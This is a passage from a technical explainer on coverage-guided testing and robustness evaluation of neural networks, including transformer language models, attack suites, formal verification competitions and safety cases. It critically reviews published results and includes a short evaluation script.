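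Dong and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A programmer who finds a bug can correct the faulty line and leave the rest of the program alone. Retraining a network adjusts all its weights and can make it rather different, so more thorough testing doesn't directly lead to a more thorough repair.

### Language models: failures against harmless noise

Ren and colleagues published the first broad evaluation of these criteria on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each of its layers has an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

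They had to choose which numbers in a layer to count as neurons. In the attention block, they counted the combined outputs of the attention heads (parts that work in parallel) and the result of the weighted sum that follows. In the feed-forward block, they counted the intermediate activations and the final outputs. They left out the queries, keys and values, which the attention block uses to decide how much each token should influence the others. They then averaged each neuron's value over all the tokens in a text.

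The study covers six open models: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, GPT-2, Llama-2 and T5. They have between 12 million and 7 billion parameters, and most of them date from 2018 or 2019. Four of the tasks are classification:

- sorting news stories by topic
- judging whether a film review is positive
- deciding whether two questions mean the same thing
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another

The other two are translation and summarization. The 11 settings compared were NC at several thresholds, KMNC with several section counts, NBC, SNAC, NLC, NLC+ and causal coverage.

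One experiment tests whether higher coverage is a sign of failures, and it has a better control than most. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 correctly classified texts. They made one altered copy of each that fooled the model and another that didn't, using similar small edits. In one of their examples, changing "How" to "Htow" leaves the model's answer unchanged, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reverses it. They then added each kind of copy to the original texts and measured how much coverage rose, in percentage points:

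| Criterion | Decoder-only models: noise, adversarial | Encoder-only models: noise, adversarial | Encoder-decoder models: noise, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9, 4.1 | 2.4, 2.6 | 2.8, 3.0 |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 3.8, 4.2 | 2.8, 2.9 | 4.2, 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6, 22.1 | 19.3, 19.8 | 20.8, 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8, 22.6 | 19.4, 20.1 | 20.6, 20.9 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.7, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.6 |

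(Decoder-only models, such as Llama-2, predict text one token at a time. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, read a whole text at once, and T5 combines the two designs.)

Ren and colleagues report that adversarial texts added only 0.32% more coverage on average than harmless edits did. Their results section also gives this figure as 0.28%, and the changes they print, including those for settings not shown here, average 0.23 percentage points. Whichever is right, the harmless edits alone produced about 95% of the increase. They raised NBC and SNAC by around 20 points without causing any failures, so a tester who saw such a jump would learn almost nothing about whether the new texts had exposed errors.

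Most of the small differences were statistically significant, except those for NLC and NLC+. But the differences may have little to do with errors. An attack keeps editing a text until the model's answer changes, so the adversarial texts may differ more from the originals.

### Language models: diversity and class balance

The criteria did better at recognizing varied test sets. Ren and colleagues repeated Yuan and colleagues' disputed diversity ranking, in which real texts should score highest and the smaller of two artificial sets lowest. Ren and colleagues report the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations, each combining a setting with BERT, T5 or Llama-2. One of the 26 appears to be a mistake, because NLC+ on T5 gave the real texts 0.479 and the larger artificial set 0.481.

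Most of the exceptions came from NLC and NLC+ or from saturated scores, such as BERT's neuron coverage at low thresholds. For translation and summarization, the order was as expected in 18 of 22 configurations.

To test class balance, Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. However, in 29 of the 33, the score reported for the two-class set matches, to three decimal places, the score for the original 5,000 texts, which are balanced across all classes. Two of the four tasks have more than two classes, so their scores should differ at least slightly. Ren and colleagues may have used the original set in place of the two-class set, which would make the effect of class balance easier to detect.

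Guo and colleagues summarize a 2024 paper by Yan et al. that found less favourable results for image models. Neuron coverage and KMNC rose with the number of classes in the test set, mainly when there were few classes, while NBC and surprise coverage had little relation to the number of classes. On the language models, NBC ranked all three sets correctly every time.

Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to choose a varied sample when people can label only some of the data. This use is sensible even if coverage isn't linked to errors. For class balance, though, counting the model's predicted labels would be simpler and probably more accurate.

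### Language models: guided generation

Ren and colleagues also tested whether coverage guidance helps a search. They started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 mutants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided runs returned mutants to the queue if they kept their label and raised coverage. For translation and summarization, the researchers measured damage by the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely the output matches a reference text.

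| Guidance | Failures in 10,000 mutants | Time, classification | Fall in BLEU | Time, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,589 | not reported | 7.11% | not reported |
| NC | 1,604 | 97 s | 7.56% | 2,146 s |
| NBC | 1,815 | 115 s | 7.94% | 2,990 s |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 157 s | 7.61% | 3,842 s |
| all three | 2,045 | 265 s | 10.65% | 7,702 s |

Using all three criteria raised the failure rate from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more failures. The paper's introduction puts the gain at 3.35%, but none of its tables supports that number.

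Neuron coverage alone added only 15 failures. This is no evidence of a benefit, because two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 50 even if all the mutants were independent. The 13% to 14% gains for NBC and SNAC are too large to dismiss for that reason, although Ren and colleagues don't report how much the counts varied between runs.

They argue that each criterion gives a weak signal that becomes useful over many rounds, because the search keeps building on the mutants that reached new behaviour. The results fit this account, but repeated mutation is a simpler explanation that also fits. The unguided run appears to mutate only the original texts, while the guided runs can mutate a text several times. A text with five words replaced by synonyms is more likely to fool a model than a text with one, but its meaning is also more likely to have changed.

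The combined run would benefit most from this, because a gain on any of the three criteria puts mutants in the queue. The printed algorithm also measures coverage only once per batch, so one unusual mutant causes every passing mutant in its batch to be added. A run that returned randomly chosen passing mutants to the queue at the same rate would show how much of the 29% comes from coverage.

The comparison also gives each run the same number of mutants rather than the same amount of time. At its own failure rate, the unguided run would need about 2,870 more mutants to reach 2,045 failures. If guidance added the 265 seconds, the unguided run could test those extra mutants in that time at 11 a second. A modern graphics card can run a model of BERT's size on hundreds of short texts a second, so unguided mutation would probably have found more failures in the same time, at least for the smaller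 models.

Ren and colleagues released their code as LLMCoverageKit. It adapts the published criteria to transformers in PyTorch, so testers don't have to convert their models to Keras, which DeepConcolic requires. They ran their experiments with Python 3.7.11, PyTorch 1.9.0, Hugging Face Transformers 4.30.2 and TextAttack 0.3.9, which supplies the attacks. Those are the safest versions to install, although Python 3.7 has had no official updates since 2023. Like the gradient-based tools, the code can't test a model that is available only through an online service.

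Few other results exist to compare with these. Guo and colleagues, whose literature search ended in April 2025, describe coverage-guided testing of GPT-style models as largely unexplored. Earlier work on text mostly used recurrent networks. Ren and colleagues leave for future work prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. They expect testing for it to need new kinds of mutation because injected instructions, unlike typos, are deliberate and meaningful.

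### Why the results disagree

**Saturated criteria.** Saturation explains some of the poor results for neuron coverage at low thresholds, and Dong and colleagues suspect it explains much of their own result. But it doesn't explain every poor result. In Chen and colleagues' example, KMNC could still rise well above 58.53%, yet ordinary images raised it more than adversarial ones did. Raising the threshold or using more sections would give a search more targets, but would not by itself make the new targets more relevant to errors.

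Many results that favour coverage guidance come from unequal comparisons, either of a larger test set with a smaller one or of a search that can build on its own mutants with one that can't. When Chen and colleagues made the test sets equal in size, most of the apparent connection between coverage and adversarial inputs disappeared. Nobody has yet shown how much of its advantage guided search would keep if both searches ran for the same time and could reuse their mutants.

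**Invalid inputs.** Heavily distorted inputs can raise coverage and the failure count together. On Chen and colleagues' ResNet-20, SNAC had a correlation of 0.72 with the share of adversarial images when the fast gradient sign method made them, but only 0.06 to 0.14 when three other attacks did. Unlike the fast gradient sign method, those three try to keep their changes small. Chen and colleagues think the method's images are more often far from normal ones, or even irrelevant to the task, and so push neurons outside their usual range more easily. Part of SNAC's relatively good record may therefore reflect how distorted the images were. Checking a random sample of any run's failures by eye would show whether they come from heavily distorted inputs.

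## What a finished run shows about robustness

Once a person has confirmed that a failure is valid, it settles one question for good. To call a network robust at an input x, up to a distance ε, is to make a claim about every input nearby:

for every valid x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, label(x′) = label(x)

A single valid adversarial example disproves the claim that the network is robust, however many other tests pass. It doesn't prove anything about other inputs or show how often such an input would occur in practice.

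A run without failures does not prove that the network is robust. A clothing image of 784 pixels has 199,920 variants that differ from it in one pixel and about 20 billion that differ in two, and a hundred passing tests rule out failures on only a hundred of them.

### Why 4 failures in 92 tests is not a 4% failure rate

In DeepConcolic's neuron coverage run on a clothing image, 4 of the 92 generated tests (4.3%) were adversarial. The textbook 95% confidence interval is 1.7% to 10.7%, but it assumes that the tests are independent random draws from some population. These 92 were all derived from one image, and the search picked each change because it activated a chosen neuron.

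Suppose that only 20 of the image's 199,920 one-pixel variants fool the network. A random variant would then have a 0.01% chance of failing, and 92 random variants would probably include no failures. A search that favours extreme pixel changes could find four failures in 92 variants, a rate of 4.3%, which is more than 400 times the true rate. A search can also underestimate the true rate if it targets neurons that have little to do with mistakes.

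The share also changes with the settings. In DeepConcolic's 2018 experiments, it changed for the same network when only the distance measure was different.

Comparing two networks by their failure shares is risky for the same reason. Each network has its own uncovered neurons, so the tool searches different parts of the input space for each one, even with identical settings.

### Three other ways to assess robustness

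| Method | Inputs it examines | What it supports if it finds no failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage-guided testing | mutants that reach new internal behaviour | this search found nothing |
| Attack suite | the worst inputs that several attacks can find near each test image | these attacks found nothing |
| Formal verification | every input in a defined region | the region contains no failure, if the verifier is correct |
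| Statistical estimate | a random sample from expected use | the failure rate in that use is probably below a stated limit |

### Attack suites

AutoAttack, the usual suite for image classifiers, runs four attacks on each test image. Two of them, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, follow gradients and adjust their own step size. FAB looks for the nearest point at which the label changes. Square Attack alters random square patches and needs only the network's outputs. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under all four attacks. A better attack might cause errors on some of these images, so the figure is an upper limit on the true value.

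RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. In its main CIFAR-10 ranking, an attack may change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 grey levels. The leading network classifies 93.68% of ordinary images correctly and 73.71% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks that network first. The lowest-ranked network, which had ordinary training, scores 94.78% on ordinary images and 0.0% under attack. If attacks can make a network misclassify practically every image, a coverage tool that finds a few failures under the same limit adds almost no information about it.

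AutoAttack overestimates the robust accuracy of some networks. For three networks on the leaderboard, other evaluations lowered the figure from 75.28% to 73.10%, from 71.28% to 64.20%, and from 18.50% to 7.40%. *RobustBench* (2021), which introduced the leaderboard, invites outsiders to submit attacks designed for particular defences, so that developers don't simply tune their networks to AutoAttack.

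Another weakness is that the ranking uses a single distance limit. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, instead estimate how far each image must move before its label changes. If d(x) is the smallest failing distance that any attack finds for image x, then

robust accuracy at limit ε = share of images with d(x) > ε

Suppose the distances for five images are 1, 2, 2, 6 and 9 grey levels on network A, and 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 on network B. At a limit of 2, A scores 40% and B 100%. At a limit of 5, A still scores 40% but B scores 0%. The ranking of real networks can also change with the limit. When Scionis and colleagues varied the limit for L2 distance, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places.

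Robust accuracy should also be reported next to ordinary accuracy, because defences usually lower ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with normally trained ones. Where an exact architecture match was available, the robust networks' ordinary accuracy was on average 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points lower, depending on the dataset and distance.

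Coverage-guided testing adds little to an attack suite for small pixel changes, where attacks find more failures. It is more useful for changes that AutoAttack doesn't make, such as rotation, blur, fog or edits to a text. If a coverage tool finds a valid failure closer to a seed than any attack did, the tester can also use it to lower d(x), the distance estimate for that seed.

### Formal verification

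A verifier calculates limits on what the network can output for a whole region of inputs at once. In Sun and colleagues' toy network, let the last neuron of the second hidden layer stand for a wrong label. Its value before ReLU is −h₁ + 4h₂ + 9h₃, where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the activations of the first layer. Around the seed (0.1, 0.05), allow each input value to change by up to 0.04, so that x₁ is between 0.06 and 0.14 and x₂ between 0.01 and 0.09. Then

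- h₁, which comes from 4x₁ + x₂, is at least 0.25
- h₂, which comes from −2x₂, is always 0
- h₃, which comes from x₂ − x₁, is at most 0.03

The neuron's value is therefore at most −0.25 + 9 × 0.03 = 0.02. This is above 0, so the verifier can't yet rule out activation. But the estimate is too high, because h₁ is lowest when x₂ is 0.01 and h₃ is highest when x₂ is 0.09, so the two can't happen together.

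Splitting the region at x₂ = 0.05 solves the problem. In the lower half, h₃ is 0 and the neuron's value is at most −0.25. In the upper half, h₁ is at least 0.29, so the value is at most −0.29 + 0.27 = −0.02. Both limits are below 0, which proves that no change of up to 0.04 activates the neuron. The constraint solver in the earlier example found an input that activates it at a distance of 0.043, so the smallest change that activates the neuron is greater than 0.04 and at most 0.043.

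Modern verifiers use tighter limits and make many such splits on a graphics processor. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

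The 94% figure doesn't apply to large networks. Almost a third of the problems concern text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and only 18 concern VGG-16, which has 138 million.

One set of results shows how much computation it currently takes to prove robustness on image classifiers. Developers trained these CIFAR-10 networks to make proofs easier, and α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. The last column adds the timeouts to the share proved robust, since any image that timed out might be robust.

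| Network | Largest pixel change | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.0–72.6% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.5–36.8% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.6–35.9% |

At 8/255, these networks have far lower ordinary accuracy than the top model on RobustBench, and their proved accuracy is less than half that model's accuracy under attack. A developer who needs proofs currently has to accept a much less accurate classifier.

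Robustness to realistic changes can be proved, but the proofs cover small regions. In one competition benchmark, an indoor camera moves by distances such as 0.01 millimetres, much less than a real robot vibrates.

Verifiers also give wrong results. Ladner and colleagues count 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Saved tests can help find such errors. If a saved test is a valid failure inside a region that a verifier has declared safe, either the verifier has a bug or it calculates the network's output slightly differently from the testing tool. Because programs can differ in this way, the competition's organizers recalculate every counterexample with a fixed version of the same software.

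Searching for counterexamples before attempting a proof also saves time. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs a gradient attack and then tries a quick proof. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Coverage-guided tests could do the search instead, though a gradient attack is the more natural choice for the small pixel changes in most of these problems.

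### Statistical estimates

To estimate how often a network will fail in use, the tester draws inputs at random from that use, labels them and counts the errors. If n independent inputs produce no errors, the 95% upper limit p on the failure rate satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 random inputs without an error. With 92 random inputs and no errors, the upper limit on that rate would be 3.2%.

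The sample has to represent the conditions that the claim covers. Three thousand frames from one drive on a sunny day don't amount to 3,000 independent samples of the conditions a car will meet, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and none shows snow. The result is also weak evidence of how the network would perform against an attacker, who won't choose inputs at random.

Conformal prediction applies similar reasoning to a network's outputs. Suppose a tester measures some output error on 999 random inputs and then draws one more in the same way. Each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to have the largest error, so the chance that the new input's error exceeds all the others is at most 0.1%. This method requires no knowledge of the network's structure, but unlike a proof, it doesn't rule out rare failures.

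Two of the 2026 competition's tools, NNV and n2v, offer conformal methods for networks too large for their exact analysis. NNV settled 1,991 problems and n2v 1,677, with no incorrect results recorded for either. These totals combine results from conformal and exact methods, so they don't show how reliable the conformal answers are.

Coverage-guided testing can find rare failures that a random sample would miss, and it can suggest conditions to sample more heavily, such as fog. Adding its tests to the random sample would bias the estimate of how often the network fails. Weighting each test according to how likely it was in real use and how likely the tool was to generate it could correct for this, but the tools' documented outputs don't include those probabilities.

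### A reporting template

Guo and colleagues list the lack of standardized evaluation among the field's open problems. A one-page report would let readers judge a run without repeating it. The middle column below describes a 92-test run that Berthier and colleagues published as a tutorial example, not as an assessment of the network, so the gaps are not a criticism of their work.

| Item | The run with 92 tests | What a full report would add |
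|---|---|---|
| Model | `fashion_mnist_medium.h5`, a clothing classifier | checksum and ordinary accuracy |
| Seeds | one random, correctly classified image | its label and position in the dataset; more seeds from every class |
| Criterion and layers | neuron coverage, threshold 0, 26,916 neurons in three ReLU layers | separate scores for each layer |
| Validity rule | L0 distance with the default limit | the number of pixels that may change; a person's verdict on each failure |
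| Limit and time | 100 attempts, under a minute on a quad-core processor | exact time |
| Coverage | 36.5% before, 56.9% after | – |
| Failures | 4 of 92 tests, all from one seed; the log shows one that changed a single pixel | original label, wrong label and distance from the original image for each |
| Unguided baseline | none | the same seeds, changes and time, without coverage |
| Repeated runs | none | lowest, median and highest result of at least five runs |

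If a person accepts the four images, the run supports the conclusion that DeepConcolic started from one correctly classified image and found four altered copies with a different label in under a minute. It doesn't support a robustness score for the classifier or the claim that coverage helped.

The missing baseline would be easy to supply for one-pixel changes. The pixel search begins with 7,840 one-pixel variants of the seed, ten for each pixel. This script runs all of them through the network, with the seed stored in `seed.npy` as a 28 × 28 × 1 array scaled from 0 to 1:

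```
import numpy as np
from tensorflow import keras

model = keras.models.load_model('saved_models/fashion_mnist_medium.h5')
x = np.load('seed.npy')
label = model.predict(x[None]).argmax()
tests = np.repeat(x[None], 7840, axis=0)
for i in range(7840):
    row, col = divmod(i // 10, 28)
    tests[i, row, col, 0] = (i % 10) / 9
print((model.predict(tests).argmax(axis=1) != label).sum())
```

The output is an exact count of the failures among these variants, so it needs no confidence interval. If the count is four or more, the tester could have found as many failures without measuring coverage. If it is zero, the run's failures probably depended on changes that built up over several tests, and the fair baseline is random mutation with the same number of steps.

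### How results enter a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Berthier and colleagues do not cover how to build safety cases in their tutorial, but they note that test and verification results can both serve as evidence. How much support a result provides depends on the claim being made.

Suppose a carmaker claims that its classifier reads speed limit signs correctly in rain. A valid failure in rain is evidence against that claim, even if the carmaker deletes it from the test set. The carmaker can respond by retraining the network and testing it again, restricting the claim to light rain, or showing that another part of the car, such as a map of speed limits, catches the error.

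A run without failures supports only a statement about the search, such as "20 hours of mutation from 1,000 signs found no error". That statement is useful if the same tool with the same settings has found errors in comparable networks, because those errors show that the search can detect problems. The carmaker needs a random sample from real roads in the rain to claim a failure rate, and a proof to claim that no small pixel change can alter the reading of a particular image.

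A coverage score is weaker evidence than any of these. It shows that the testers met a goal they set themselves. To use it as evidence of safety, they would have to show that the coverage criterion is connected with errors in that kind of network, but most studies have found a weak or inconsistent connection.

### What the standards say

International standards for AI describe coverage measures for neural networks but give them much less authority than aviation rules give MC/DC.

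The most explicit document is TR 29119-11, a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2020). Its chapter on white-box testing of neural networks, meaning tests that look inside the network, lists six measures: neuron, threshold, sign change, value change, sign-sign and layer coverage. The chapter also has sections on how effective the measures are and on tools. But technical reports inform readers and set no requirements. A developer can cite this one to show that neuron coverage is a recognized measure, but not to show that 90% coverage is enough.

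The newer ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing AI systems, and Part 2, published in November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), does contain requirements. It explains how to apply the general software testing standards to AI and calls for testers to choose their methods according to the system's risks. The final draft, put to a vote in June 2025, has a clause headed "Specialist test coverage measures". Unlike the 2020 report's table of contents, the draft's doesn't name individual criteria, so a developer who wants to cite Part 2 in support of neuron coverage should check that clause first.

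Other parts cover related methods. Part 3 is about verification and validation, and ISO/IEC released a draft of it in July 2025. Part 7 gives guidance on red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave, and Part 8 is about assessing systems that generate text in response to prompts.

A requirement of "90% neuron coverage" means little unless it also specifies the threshold, the layers and what counts as a neuron.
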